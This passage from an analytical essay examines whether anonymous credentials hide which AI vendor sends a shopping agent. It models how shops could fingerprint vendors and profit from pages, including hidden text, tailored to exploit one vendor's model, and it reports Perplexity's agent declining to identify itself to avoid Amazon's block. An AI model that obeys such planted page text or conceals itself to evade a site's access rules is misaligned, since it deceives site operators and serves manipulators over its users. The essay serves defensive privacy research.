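| One with 60% and forty with 1% each | 3.10 bits | 8.6 | 60% |
| One with 96% and four with 1% each | 0.32 bits | 1.3 | 96% |

Replacing Alder's four rivals with forty tiny ones more than doubles the effective set size, but the operator's best guess is just as likely to be right. A vendor that wants to know whether a shop can profit from guessing should use that likelihood as its measure.

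The shares also have to be measured from the shop's own traffic at the time in question. Suppose Cedar's agents run scheduled price checks and make 80% of the shop's requests at 3 a.m. The shop's best guess for a request at that hour is Cedar, and it will be right 80% of the time.

Nobody can yet measure each vendor's share of credentialed traffic, because no vendor seems to use such credentials for its agents in production. According to the headline of the Help Net Security article that reported DataDome's figures on Muse, half of AI bot traffic comes from Meta. That figure covers AI bots in general at one company's customers, so it is only a hint. But if one vendor sent half of a shop's credentialed traffic, the best guess at which vendor sent a given request would be right at least half the time, however many vendors shared the rest.

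### When a guess is good enough

The operator doesn't need to be certain of the vendor to profit from altering the page. Suppose an altered page earns the shop g more than the ordinary page would when it reaches the intended vendor's agents, and loses c when it reaches anyone else's. If p is the probability that the visitor comes from the intended vendor, the average result per visit is

p × g − (1 − p) × c

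which is positive when

p > c / (g + c).

In this hypothetical example, Alder's model tends to pick whatever is on the left of the page, so the shop puts its most profitable boots there. The shop earns an extra €2 per visit from Alder's agents but loses €1 per visit from the others, whose models now overlook boots they would have bought. The threshold is 1 / (2 + 1), so the shop profits from the change if more than 33% of visits come from Alder's agents.

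Alder's share is well above that. Showing the altered page to every agent would earn the shop 0.6 × €2 − 0.4 × €1 = €0.80 more per visit than the ordinary page. A page designed for Birch's model would lose 0.8 × €1 − 0.2 × €2 = €0.40 per visit, so the shop wouldn't use one.

If the shop could see every agent's vendor, it could design five pages and earn the extra €2 every time. Hiding the vendor cuts that to €0.80, but Alder's users still get the same altered page as before. The other vendors' users now get that page too, instead of pages aimed at them. The other four vendors would have to triple their traffic to bring Alder's share down to 33%.

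Equal shares among vendors would help, but a site could still benefit from tailoring its page to one of them. With five equal vendors, it benefits overall if the loss on each of the other four is less than a quarter of the gain.

A lot depends on c. Hidden text that exploits a weakness in Alder's model might alert another vendor's agent, and the resulting complaint could cost the shop far more than a few sales. If c were €18, the threshold would be 90%, and the shop could expect to lose money by trying the attack on a 60% guess. But if the other models ignore the text, c is zero and the attack pays at any share. The shop could even hide five texts in the same page, one for each vendor's model, in which case it wouldn't need to guess and hiding the vendor wouldn't protect the agent.

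### Pages that work on every agent

The same calculation applies to a page that works on any company's agent, such as Zychlinski's fake documentation, except that p is now the probability that the visitor is an agent. In a pool of anchors reserved for agents, p is 100%, which is above any threshold.

Agents need a crowd that includes people to protect them against pages like this. Suppose agents make 10% of the visits from credential holders, and the shop earns €2 from each agent that sees the altered page but loses €1 from each person the page confuses. The shop would lose €0.70 per visit on average, but if agents made half the visits, it would gain €0.50.

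Agents may already be too common for this to work everywhere. Rescorla and Barnes cite Wikimedia's figure that bots make up about 35% of its traffic, and Cloudflare's that over 50% of traffic is automated. Both are above the 33% threshold in this example. (Those totals include bots that no anchor would vouch for, so the share among credential holders could be much lower.)

An agent joins the mixed crowd by carrying its user's credential, but the content, timing and rate of its requests can still give it away. Schlesinger and colleagues leave it to the client software to prevent this.

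A crowd that mixes people and agents gives less protection against text that people can't see, because such text doesn't put customers off. But the shop would have to send the text to people too, and any of them might find it in the page's source code. Zychlinski's server avoided that risk by sending people a page without the text.

### Splitting the crowd with keys and lists

A dishonest shop or issuer can also divide the crowd into smaller ones. According to the IETF's architecture document for Privacy Pass, clients belong to the same anonymity set only if they all have the same keys and other settings.

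A separate key for each client leaves every client in a crowd of one. A shared issuer like Guild needs just one key per vendor to reveal only the vendor.

A shop can do something similar with its list of accepted anchors. In MoLE's IHAT protocol, the shop sends the list with each challenge, and the mathematics doesn't force it to send the same list every time. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a site could use different subsets of its anchors to find out which one an agent has.

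Suppose the shop has eight anchors, the five vendors plus Fir, Gorse and Hazel. It sends the agent three challenges, each listing four of them:

| Anchor | First list | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | yes | yes | yes |
| Birch | yes | yes | no |
| Cedar | yes | no | yes |
| Dogwood | yes | no | no |
| Elm | no | yes | yes |
| Fir | no | yes | no |
| Gorse | no | no | yes |
| Hazel | no | no | no |

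An agent from Cedar can redeem an endorsement for the first and third lists but not the second. Only Cedar's agents give that pattern of answers, so the shop can identify the vendor even though each proof hid the anchor among four, as designed. Each answer halves the possibilities, so a shop with 1,000 anchors would need only ten challenges.

This works only if the shop knows that all three answers came from the same agent. The proofs don't reveal that, but a cookie or an unchanged internet address would. The agent also needs a fresh endorsement for every "yes". If the agent has only one endorsement, the shop can instead offer two anchors at a time. Each refusal rules out two anchors without using up the endorsement, and the first "yes" leaves only two candidates.

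Clients that sometimes ignore optional challenges, as MoLE recommends, make a refusal less informative. A patient shop can ask again.

The shop needs fewer questions on average to identify a vendor when traffic is uneven. With the original five vendors, it can ask about Alder first, then Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. This takes 1.7 questions on average, just above the minimum of 1.67 given by the entropy. The shop may not need to identify the exact vendor. If the first answer rules out Alder, Birch accounts for half of the remaining traffic, and the page designed for Birch's model now earns €0.50 per visit instead of losing €0.40.

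An agent could refuse to answer a list with only one anchor, but the shop could add four made-up anchors. The agent would see a crowd of five, although only Alder's agents could answer. Schlesinger and colleagues list this among the problems to cover and say clients must be able to check that the anchors are real, but they don't yet say how.

Even the order of the anchor list can identify a client. MoLE's proofs match anchors by position, so everyone has to use the same order. Five anchors can be arranged in 120 orders, and ten in about 3.6 million. If the shop gave each client a different order, it could later recognise a client by checking which order makes its proof pass.

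The shop can use what it learns when an agent redeems an endorsement only if it can connect that to the agent's later page requests. The cryptography prevents the shop from making this connection, but timing may reveal it. If the shop issues a credential and someone presents one a moment later, it is probably the same agent. The shop can also delay issuing a credential until no other newcomer is around. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that clients set a time limit and not present a fresh credential if that limit has passed.

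They also describe an attack that identifies the user rather than the vendor. A shop could give every newcomer a different starting balance, then repeatedly deduct 1 and check whether anything is left. The number of checks before the balance runs out reveals the starting balance, which identifies the client. Since each presentation reveals at least one bit, twenty well-chosen checks could tell a million clients apart.

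### Checking that everyone sees the same thing

Clients can defend against separate keys and lists by comparing what they have received. *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys ways to do this for keys. It defines a set of keys as globally consistent if everyone who has a set with that identifier has the same keys. The same test would work for a list of anchors.

The client needs to ask someone other than the shop, because a dishonest shop will give each client the answer that matches that client's list.

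*Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors* (Beurdouche et al., 2023) describes one way for a client to check an issuer's key. A mirror is a server that fetches the issuer's published keys and keeps a copy for a minimum period. The client requests the mirror's copy and compares it with the key it received. If they differ, the client must not use the key. It can try another issuer or fall back on a CAPTCHA, and if it has no alternative, it should report the problem to the user. If the mirror doesn't respond, what happens next depends on the client's own policy.

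Beurdouche et al. acknowledge three limits to this check. It assumes honest mirrors, holds only while the mirror keeps its copy, and covers only clients that use the same mirrors.

The last of these is a particular problem for AI vendors. Beurdouche et al. recommend that clients use only a mirror run by a party they already trust, such as the attester, to avoid revealing users' activity to another company. For Alder's agents, that party would be Alder. The shop could then recognise each vendor's mirror by its internet address, and show one list to Alder's mirror and a different list to the others. When an unknown agent arrives, the shop would send it the list it showed Alder's mirror. Alder's agents would check with their mirror, find a match and answer, while Birch's would find a mismatch and refuse, so the shop would learn which agents were Alder's.

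A related IETF draft, also from 2023, has the attester itself check that all the clients behind it use the same issuer key. Like the earlier check, this one misses the case where Guild signs for all of Alder's users with one key and for all of Birch's with another, since both vendors' checks pass. To protect the vendor's identity, the vendors would have to compare keys or use the same mirrors.

Using several mirrors would reduce the danger from a dishonest one. Beurdouche et al. put the probability of catching an inconsistency at 1 − 1/2^(k−1) for k separate checks, which is zero for one check and about 94% for five. They don't derive the formula, and it can't hold if the same party controls all the mirrors.

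Another option is a transparency log, a public record that its operator can add to but not secretly change. The shop would have to publish each list there, and agents would ignore any list that wasn't in the log. The web already uses logs like this for the certificates that identify websites. But Davidson et al. report that most software accepts a certificate without first checking the log's signed receipt for it. When they wrote, no general-purpose log existed for the kinds of keys these schemes use.

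A log also can't stop a shop from publishing several lists openly. MoLE lets a shop set different policies for different pages, each with its own accepted anchors. Suppose the shop uses the first list in the table above for browsing, the second for searches and the third for the checkout. All clients see the same three lists, so every consistency check passes. But an agent that visits all three kinds of page still reveals whether it can satisfy each list, and the three results together identify its vendor.

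None of this is ready to protect agents. The two 2023 surveys and specifications that clients would build on have expired, although the working group published a newer version of the mirror draft in January 2024. MoLE's architecture draft lists mirrors and two kinds of log as options but doesn't choose one. Its companion draft on protocols doesn't specify how anyone would audit a shop's configuration or how a client could check it without revealing itself.

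### Limits built into the client

Client software can also refuse to present credentials when a site asks for too many. The IETF's architecture document tells clients to limit how many issuers and keys they use, both for each site and across sites. Schlesinger and colleagues want to limit how many credentials each client presents in one context. They point out that a context in a browser can extend across several sites, because links between sites can carry information about the visitor.

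They also suggest a weaker alternative to consistency checks, in which each client remembers a shop's configuration and limits how often it accepts a new one. If agents accepted only one change a day, the three-list attack would take three days, and the shop would have to recognise the agent each time it came back. This doesn't stop a shop from giving an agent a special list on its first visit.

Mozilla's PACT proposal adds a rule that each site may name only one moderator. Without it, a shop could ask a visitor for credentials from twenty moderators and use the combination of answers as a fingerprint, much like the set of issuers a visitor can use. With one moderator per site, the shop learns only whether the visitor has a valid credential from that moderator and is within its limit. But the rule doesn't control which anchors the moderator accepts, and clients would also need to stop the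 shop from naming a different moderator each time it asks.

The last defence is a minimum crowd size. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that client software makers could mark an anchor's endorsements or a moderator's credentials as unusable until enough clients hold one. A browser maker with hundreds of millions of users could count the clients that do fairly easily. The draft only says that companies may do this and doesn't suggest a minimum.

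For AI vendors, a minimum number of clients is the wrong test. Alder's ten million users would satisfy almost any minimum, even if Alder were the only vendor on the list. A dishonest shop could also meet the minimum by running thousands of fake clients itself, with only one real visitor among them. And a small, honest newcomer might never reach the minimum, because its endorsements would be useless until it had enough users, and few would join before then.

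A better rule would have agents refuse any list on which one vendor accounts for more than, say, a third of the traffic. But Alder's software has data only on Alder's agents, so it can't work out Alder's share at the shop. The shop can't see individual vendors' shares if the proofs work, and it has no reason to report them honestly anyway. The vendors would have to pool their counts for each shop, perhaps with the same private totals Mozilla proposes for scoring anchors. If they found that Alder's share was 60%, every agent on the list, including Elm's, would refuse to use its credential there.

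## What gives the vendor away outside the credential

Even if the boot shop sends every agent the same honest list of five vendors, and the proof perfectly hides which of them vouched, where the agent connects from, which browser it uses and how it clicks can still hint at its vendor. Schlesinger and colleagues leave such clues outside the scope of MoLE and say that each deployment will need its own protection against them.

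### From the first connection to the last click

The shop sees the agent's internet address before anything else. Because most agents depend on large data centres, Cloudflare expects their traffic to come from a small range of addresses. If Alder owns its addresses, the shop can find Alder's name in a public register. Some AI companies also publish their address ranges. If Alder rents servers from a cloud company, the shop finds only the cloud company's name, which it would also find for that company's other customers.

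Next, the browser and the shop's server agree on how to encrypt the connection, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The browser lists the ciphers it supports in order of preference. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded six agents and found that four listed the ChaCha20 cipher first and two listed AES first. The agents used versions of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, which sets the order according to whether the machine has special hardware for AES. The order therefore probably reflects the server an agent runs on.

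The request's headers reveal more. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent the label "HeadlessChrome" (Chrome running without a window) and left out the usual header giving the user's language. Browser Use, an open-source agent, avoided that label in one telltale header, but 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that no real browser would.

Once the page loads, a script can read details about the computer from the browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Meta's agent, Manus, consistently reported 6 cores, 4 GB of memory and no fonts.

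The script can also record what the agent does. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude's browser extension normally filled a whole box at once. Manus pressed keys one by one, about a thousandth of a second apart. Skyvern, another open-source agent, inserted all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and then typed the rest.

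If a customer's agent reveals once that it comes from Alder, the shop can store that with the customer's account and use it on every later visit, even though the account doesn't name the vendor by itself. A cookie works the same way.

The credential can also reveal the vendor if the agent waits for the shop's challenge before fetching an endorsement. Suppose Alder's server takes 100 milliseconds to issue one and Birch's takes 400. The shop can time the agent's answer and make a good guess at the vendor without breaking any cryptography. Schlesinger and colleagues consider this kind of delay particularly serious if the anchor shares its records, because the anchor may know which user or device asked for the endorsement.

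### How well researchers can tell agents apart

Kang and colleagues built a website with seven pages to visit and sent each of their six agents through it 30 times. They also sent 30 people through it, and three ordinary web crawlers 30 times each. They then trained a classifier on all but one run of each kind and tested it on the runs they left out, repeating this until they had tested every run.

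The classifier identified the kind of visitor 77% of the time from the TLS handshake and related connection settings, 82% from the headers, 86% from the timing of requests and 100% from behaviour. The crawlers were very easy to recognise, which raised the first three figures, so the scores for individual agents are more informative. These F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the classifier found most of an agent's visits and rarely mistook other visitors for it.

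| | TLS | Headers | Timing | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| AutoGen | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The classifier never identified Gemini from the handshake or the headers alone, because Gemini looked almost the same as Claude and ChatGPT. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. The similarity may also result from the test setup, since developers can run Claude's and Gemini's browsing models in a browser they choose. Either way, the agents from the companies with the most users were the hardest to tell apart before they started clicking.

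The perfect score for behaviour comes from a site designed to bring out differences between agents, with buttons that responded late or did nothing. Kang and colleagues didn't test the classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect it to get worse as the agents change.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test, in which seven agent products and 56 students did the same three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum), with 1,000 runs for each product. When choosing only among the agents, their classifier scored 0.80 using browser properties and almost 1.00 using behaviour. On a task it hadn't seen in training, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but combining the two kinds of evidence kept it above 0.93.

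Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers tested all the agents that run on a user's computer on their own three machines. OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser properties on the same Mac, so the classifier confused them. Real customers have thousands of different computers, and the classifier would first have to learn which differences come from the agent rather than the computer.

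Both classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so they would give any new agent the name of an old one.

A shop that wants to exploit an agent's habits may care more about the model than the vendor. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model from clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. They ran 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness (the software that connects a model to a browser). Their classifier's average score was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

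The classifier did much worse outside the conditions it was trained in. When six of the models ran in a different harness, it did about as well as guessing. When it was trained on one website and tested on the other, it scored below 0.30. So a shop would need examples from its own pages and from each harness its visitors use. It could collect them by running the agents itself, and retraining the classifier on all 14 models took about three seconds.

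### What 82% accuracy does to a crowd of five

On average, Wang and colleagues' classifier recognised 82% of each agent's visits from browser properties alone. Suppose the boot shop had an equally accurate test for its five vendors, and that it misattributed the other 18% of each vendor's visits evenly among the other four, at 4.5% each. An agent arrives, and the test identifies its vendor as Cedar.

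Bayes' rule combines the result with what the shop already knew. For each vendor, the shop multiplies its share of traffic by the chance that one of its agents would produce this result, then divides by the total:

| | Share of traffic | Chance of the result "Cedar" | Share × chance | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 4.5% | 2.700% | 22% |
| Birch | 20% | 4.5% | 0.900% | 7% |
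| Cedar | 10% | 82% | 8.200% | 67% |
| Dogwood | 5% | 4.5% | 0.225% | 2% |
| Elm | 5% | 4.5% | 0.225% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.250% | 100% |

Cedar's probability has risen from 10% to 67%. It is lower than 82% because Alder sends so many agents that even the few mistaken for Cedar's add up. If the result were "Alder", the shop could be 96% sure.

The shop would now name the right vendor in 82% of all visits, compared with 60% if it always guessed Alder. The effective set size falls from 3.2 vendors to about 1.7.

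In the earlier example, the shop made an extra €0.80 per visit by showing everyone Alder's page, and would have made €2 if it had known every vendor. With this test, it would gain €2 on 82% of visits and lose €1 on the rest, for an average gain of €1.46 per visit. The shop therefore recovers more than half of what it lost because of the credential.

The hidden-text attack was worthwhile only if the shop was at least 90% sure of the agent's vendor, so a result of "Alder" would be enough but "Cedar" would not.

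In practice, the test's mistakes are not spread evenly across vendors. If Alder and Cedar used the same browser on the same kind of server, the test could only narrow an agent's origin to those two vendors. The probability would be 86% for Alder and 14% for Cedar, so the shop would guess Alder. A small vendor can therefore hide well by looking like a large one, but this doesn't help the large one hide.

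### Closing the leaks

No remedy covers everything:

| | What it hides from the shop | What the shop still sees | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop proxy | The vendor's address | The TLS handshake, headers, browser and behaviour | Two relay companies and several vendors |
| Oblivious HTTP | The vendor's address and TLS handshake | The headers and whatever scripts report | A relay company, several vendors and the shop |
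| Agent on the user's device | The vendor's address | The user's address, the browser and behaviour | The vendor and the user |
| Uniform browser | Differences in TLS, headers and browser properties | The address and behaviour | All the vendors |
| Endorsements fetched in advance | The wait for the anchor | Everything else | The vendor |

A two-hop proxy passes the connection through two relays run by different companies, as Apple's Private Relay does for people. The first company can see that the connection comes from Alder, and the second can see that it is going to the boot shop, but neither can see both. The relays forward the encrypted connection between the agent and the shop unchanged, so the shop still receives the browser's own TLS handshake.

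Oblivious HTTP, an IETF standard from 2024, hides the handshake as well. The agent encrypts its whole request with the public key of the shop's gateway and sends it to a relay. The relay receives Alder's address but can't decrypt the request. It forwards the request to the gateway, which decrypts it but receives only the relay's address. Oblivious HTTP suits short, separate messages better than a browsing session with logins and scripts. The shop would also have to provide the gateway, and it has little reason to do so if it profits from knowing the vendor.

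In both cases, several vendors must share the relay, because a relay that carries only Alder's agents identifies Alder. The relay companies also must not pool their records with each other or with the shop.

Suppose each relay adds 20 milliseconds to a round trip and a page needs five round trips in a row. Two relays then add a fifth of a second per page, or six seconds for thirty pages opened one after another. If a page is 2 megabytes and each relay charges 5 cents per gigabyte, comparing boots on 600 pages costs an extra 12 cents. Alder could pay that out of a €20 subscription, but Cedar's users sign up with only an email address, so Cedar may have no subscription revenue to cover it.

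Running the agent on the user's own computer avoids relay fees, and the vendor doesn't have to pay for a cloud browser. But the computer has to stay on, and the shop sees the user's home IP address instead of the vendor's. This makes it a poor choice for someone who worries more about personalized prices than about the shop learning which assistant they use.

Requests from the vendor's servers can also reveal which vendor a local agent comes from. Wang and colleagues noticed that while Claude and Perplexity's Comet were running on the researchers' computers, the companies' servers also sent requests to the test site, under names like ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. Zychlinski points out that if the agent runs as a browser extension, a page can also probe for the extension's ID.

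A uniform browser build would give every vendor's agents the same fonts, screen size, headers and TLS settings. Tor's browser does something similar for people. The vendors would have to agree on one build and update it at the same time, because if one vendor updated a week late, its agents would stand out by their version number. This would take engineering time and give rivals influence over each other's products.

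A vendor that changes its settings when others don't can make itself easier to recognise. Skyvern replaced its computer's actual time zone and screen size with made-up ones, and the result matched no other agent in Wang and colleagues' test.

Agents that share a browser still behave differently. Even if vendors also shared a harness, so that every agent typed and scrolled in the same way, their models might still be distinguishable. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran all 14 models in one harness, and their classifier still told most of them apart.

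Adding random delays between the agents' actions sharply lowered the score of a classifier trained on normal visits, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of that score. The delays also slow the agents down. At an average of 2.5 seconds each, they add about four minutes to a task of 100 actions. Giving the agents a fixed browsing procedure didn't work either, because retraining the classifier restored its score.

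The easiest fix is to fetch endorsements in advance, which a vendor can do alone. Schlesinger and colleagues advise against fetching them in direct response to a shop's request, and want the shop to send everything the client needs at the start. Some endorsements may expire before the agent uses them, and the agent must still avoid showing a new credential right after the shop issues it.

Relays are also weak because encryption doesn't hide the amount of data or its timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper between a user and an agent could identify the agent from these patterns, though the shop can't do this.

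### Is the credential worth having anyway?

If Alder runs its agents from addresses registered in its own name, hiding its signature is pointless, because the shop can look up the address for free. Hiding the signature is also pointless if an agent stays on the site for several minutes and the near-perfect scores for identifying vendors by behaviour hold up outside the laboratory. A vendor that adopts an anonymous credential and changes nothing else therefore doesn't give its users the privacy the credential is meant to provide.

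The main counterargument is that sites collect these signals partly because they have nothing better. Cloudflare argues that without a way to prove things anonymously, "every gate requires fingerprints". A site that wants to limit requests has to recognise the visitor somehow, and the details it uses to do so also work for tracking. With a credential, the site can openly request proof instead, and the client can refuse.

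A proof that an agent is within its limit removes only part of a site's excuse for recognising agents. Wang and colleagues mention security, traffic statistics and billing among the reasons sites want to do so, and the proof doesn't address all of these. It also leaves the financial motive in place, so a shop that earns an extra €0.66 per visit from guessing the vendor will keep guessing unless a browser maker or a regulator stops it. Stopping it would be easier if the shop could no longer claim that it needed the data to keep out abusers.

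The credential also makes the other remedies usable, because it gives the shop a reason to accept an agent that hides its origin behind a relay. Cloudflare notes that sites already block traffic from shared proxies, so without a credential such an agent might not get in at all.

Using a shared relay and a common browser together would hide the vendor best on short visits. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier scored only 0.27 after ten recorded events, compared with 0.72 after a hundred, so an agent that took both measures, read one page of boots and left might well keep its vendor hidden. The shop's best response would be to make the visit longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site could put a harmless page in front of its real content and use it to identify the agent. The extra page would annoy human customers unless the shop accepted credentials that only agents carry and could send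 just those visitors through it.

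## Who decides which agents are admitted

Someone chose the five vendors on the boot shop's list. Suppose a two-person company called Fir builds a better shopping agent than any of theirs and has 300 users. Once Fir is on the list, the cryptography can hide its agents among the others. Until then, Fir's agents get a CAPTCHA or a refusal, however well they behave.

In MoLE, an anchor decides whom to endorse, and a moderator decides which anchors to accept and how much a newcomer may do. A shop chooses a moderator or acts as its own. Browser makers also influence admission, because a browser can decline to answer a shop's request for a credential.

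Schlesinger and colleagues separate anchors from moderators partly to spread this power. If the party controlling access also had to know the users, only companies with many accounts could fill that role. Mozilla adds that nobody needs a dominant company's consent to start an anchor or a moderator. Fir could become an anchor, but it would still have to persuade each moderator to list it. Mozilla concedes that moderators' caution about new anchors could create a new kind of gatekeeper.

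### The pull towards one big moderator

If twenty shops share a moderator, Alder doesn't have to give every account a separate endorsement for each shop. Sharing also limits abuse. If each shop allows a newcomer 200 requests, a bad account with twenty endorsements can make 4,000, but under one moderator it gets 200 in all. Schlesinger and colleagues list this advantage of sharing among their design's remaining risks. A moderator that serves more sites also sees more client behavior, so it moderates better as it grows.

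Mozilla answers that each site still chooses its own moderator. But a small shop will probably accept its moderator's list of anchors, much as it accepts the default settings of any security product. If one moderator served half the shops on the web, its default list would matter far more to Fir than any shop owner's freedom to change it.

One company can fill several roles. Google makes Chrome, sells AI agents, runs reCAPTCHA and has accounts that could be the basis for endorsements. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, signs tokens and offers remote browsers for agents. MoLE's privacy protections are meant to hold even in these cases, because the design assumes that anchors and moderators may collude. These protections keep users from being tracked, but they don't help an AI vendor whose competitor draws up the list.

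### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes limiting access as a choice of two properties out of three: decentralisation, meaning that nobody controls who takes part; anonymity; and accountability, meaning that misconduct has consequences for whoever is behind it. The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back with a new account. Logging in with an account from another company adds accountability but gives up anonymity. Cloudflare thinks that combining anonymity with accountability probably takes rules and someone to enforce them, and says no widely deployed system achieves both for the same party.

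The schemes for agents fit this pattern fairly well:

| | Decentralised? | Anonymous? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, anyone can publish a key | No | Yes, the signer has a name to lose |
| Apple's Private Access Tokens | No, Apple decides who qualifies | Yes | In part, through a cap |
| Group signature with an opener | No, one party admits members and another can name them | Until the opener acts | Yes |
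| MoLE, if built as drafted | Yes, if sites use different moderators and lists | Yes, among the listed anchors | In part, through loss of standing |

Cloudflare bases the trade-off on existing systems and offers no proof that it must hold. As the table shows, accountability also comes in degrees. Still, the tension arises because an abuser needs only one careless anchor if anyone can vouch for clients and nobody can see who vouched. Somebody has to find and remove that anchor, and whoever does this for many sites has power over admission.

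Cloudflare's closest precedent is the system of certificates that identify websites. Any company can apply to issue certificates, but browser makers decide which issuers to trust and remove those that break the rules. This has worked tolerably well. If agents used the same system, the companies deciding who can vouch for AI assistants might be Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, three of which sell AI assistants themselves.

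Cloudflare says it wants all three properties anyway and treats decentralisation as mandatory, but admits that it doesn't fully know how to build such a system. It proposes judging any new method by whether anyone, anywhere in the world, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. Cloudflare says the work should stop if attestation by a few device makers becomes the only proof that sites accept.

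It's a good test, but you can't tell from a specification alone whether a method passes. Suppose someone writes a shopping agent at home. The boot shop would admit the agent if it accepts endorsements from email providers, but not if it accepts them only from a pool of large AI vendors. MoLE allows either list. The test also doesn't define how much access is enough, so it's unclear whether a method passes if a newcomer gets only one page before the shop decides whether to trust it.

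One objection is that Cloudflare is proposing rules for a market in which it sells. Its customers pay it to decide which visitors to challenge, and a web where every agent needs a credential would give it more to check. Its engineers wrote the first Web Bot Auth proposal and helped write MoLE. The company may be sincere and still benefit from the rules. Working with browser makers makes it harder for Cloudflare to write the rules alone, but it doesn't give Fir a say in them.

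Cloudflare itself raises what seems to me the more serious worry, though it concerns the technology more than the company.

A system for proving one fact can be extended to require proof of others. A site that now asks for proof of a solved puzzle could later require proof of an Apple or Google account, which would shut out everyone without one. Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access and that the alternative to anonymous proofs is fingerprinting. That is a fair reason to prefer anonymous proofs, but it doesn't limit what sites may ask people to prove.

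### Why sites want a name

The charter of the Web Bot Auth working group, in the IETF's *WG Action*, lists three reasons sites want to identify automated visitors: to manage resources and access, to prevent impersonation, and to offer those visitors a different level of service. Anonymous credentials can handle much of the resource and access management, and they can support a different level of service if only agents carry them. Preventing impersonation requires an agent to name its vendor, because a site can't check that a visitor really is Alder's agent unless the agent claims to be.

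Retailers have further reasons to identify agents. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Walmart and Sephora have opened their sites to selected AI shopping tools, while eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block some agent activity. A site that admits only some tools must be able to recognise them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. Such a contract would require a company to sign it and a way to tell that company's agents from others.

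To address some of its complaints about agents, a site only has to know that a visitor is an agent. For example, Amazon argued that agent traffic forces it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

According to NDTV Profit, Visa tested 22 models and found that shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and that in more than half of those failures the agent bought something that didn't match the request. Companies differ on who pays for such mistakes. Best Buy's terms make the customer responsible for what an agent does, while American Express covers some charges caused by agents' errors and Stripe protects certain purchases made through its Link wallet. None of these arrangements obviously requires the shop to know the vendor, since the shop already has a customer and a card. The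 vendor's name matters if the shop wants to recover its costs from the vendor or audit what the agent did.

Payment schemes may still reveal the agent's name. Skyfire is developing systems to verify agents and check whether the customer authorised a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth, so a participating agent identifies itself with a signature. An agent could browse anonymously and give its name only at the checkout, which would suit shops such as Gap and Coach that let agents browse but not buy. The shop could then remember the name for the customer's later visits, but a more private scheme could give it only to the card company.

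For now, sites lose little by requiring agents to name their vendor. Bain & Company estimates that agents make 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 orders a month would lose 40 orders if it refused every agent and none of those customers came back in person.

### Amazon and the agent that didn't declare itself

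Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet runs on the user's computer, but its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity chose not to use a browser label that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law.

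Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but a higher court put it on hold during the appeal before it took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Mozilla and other organisations supported Perplexity in the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. The user's browser had contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers had only exchanged screenshots and instructions with that browser. The court therefore found that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals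 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they were deciding only what "access" means in this law, on these facts, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to visit sites in disguise. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where that leaves the users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may be breaking its terms.

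The location of the browser also matters. National Law Review notes that a case could come out differently if the AI company's own servers contacted the site. Alder's cloud agents work that way, so Alder can rely on the ruling much less than Perplexity can.

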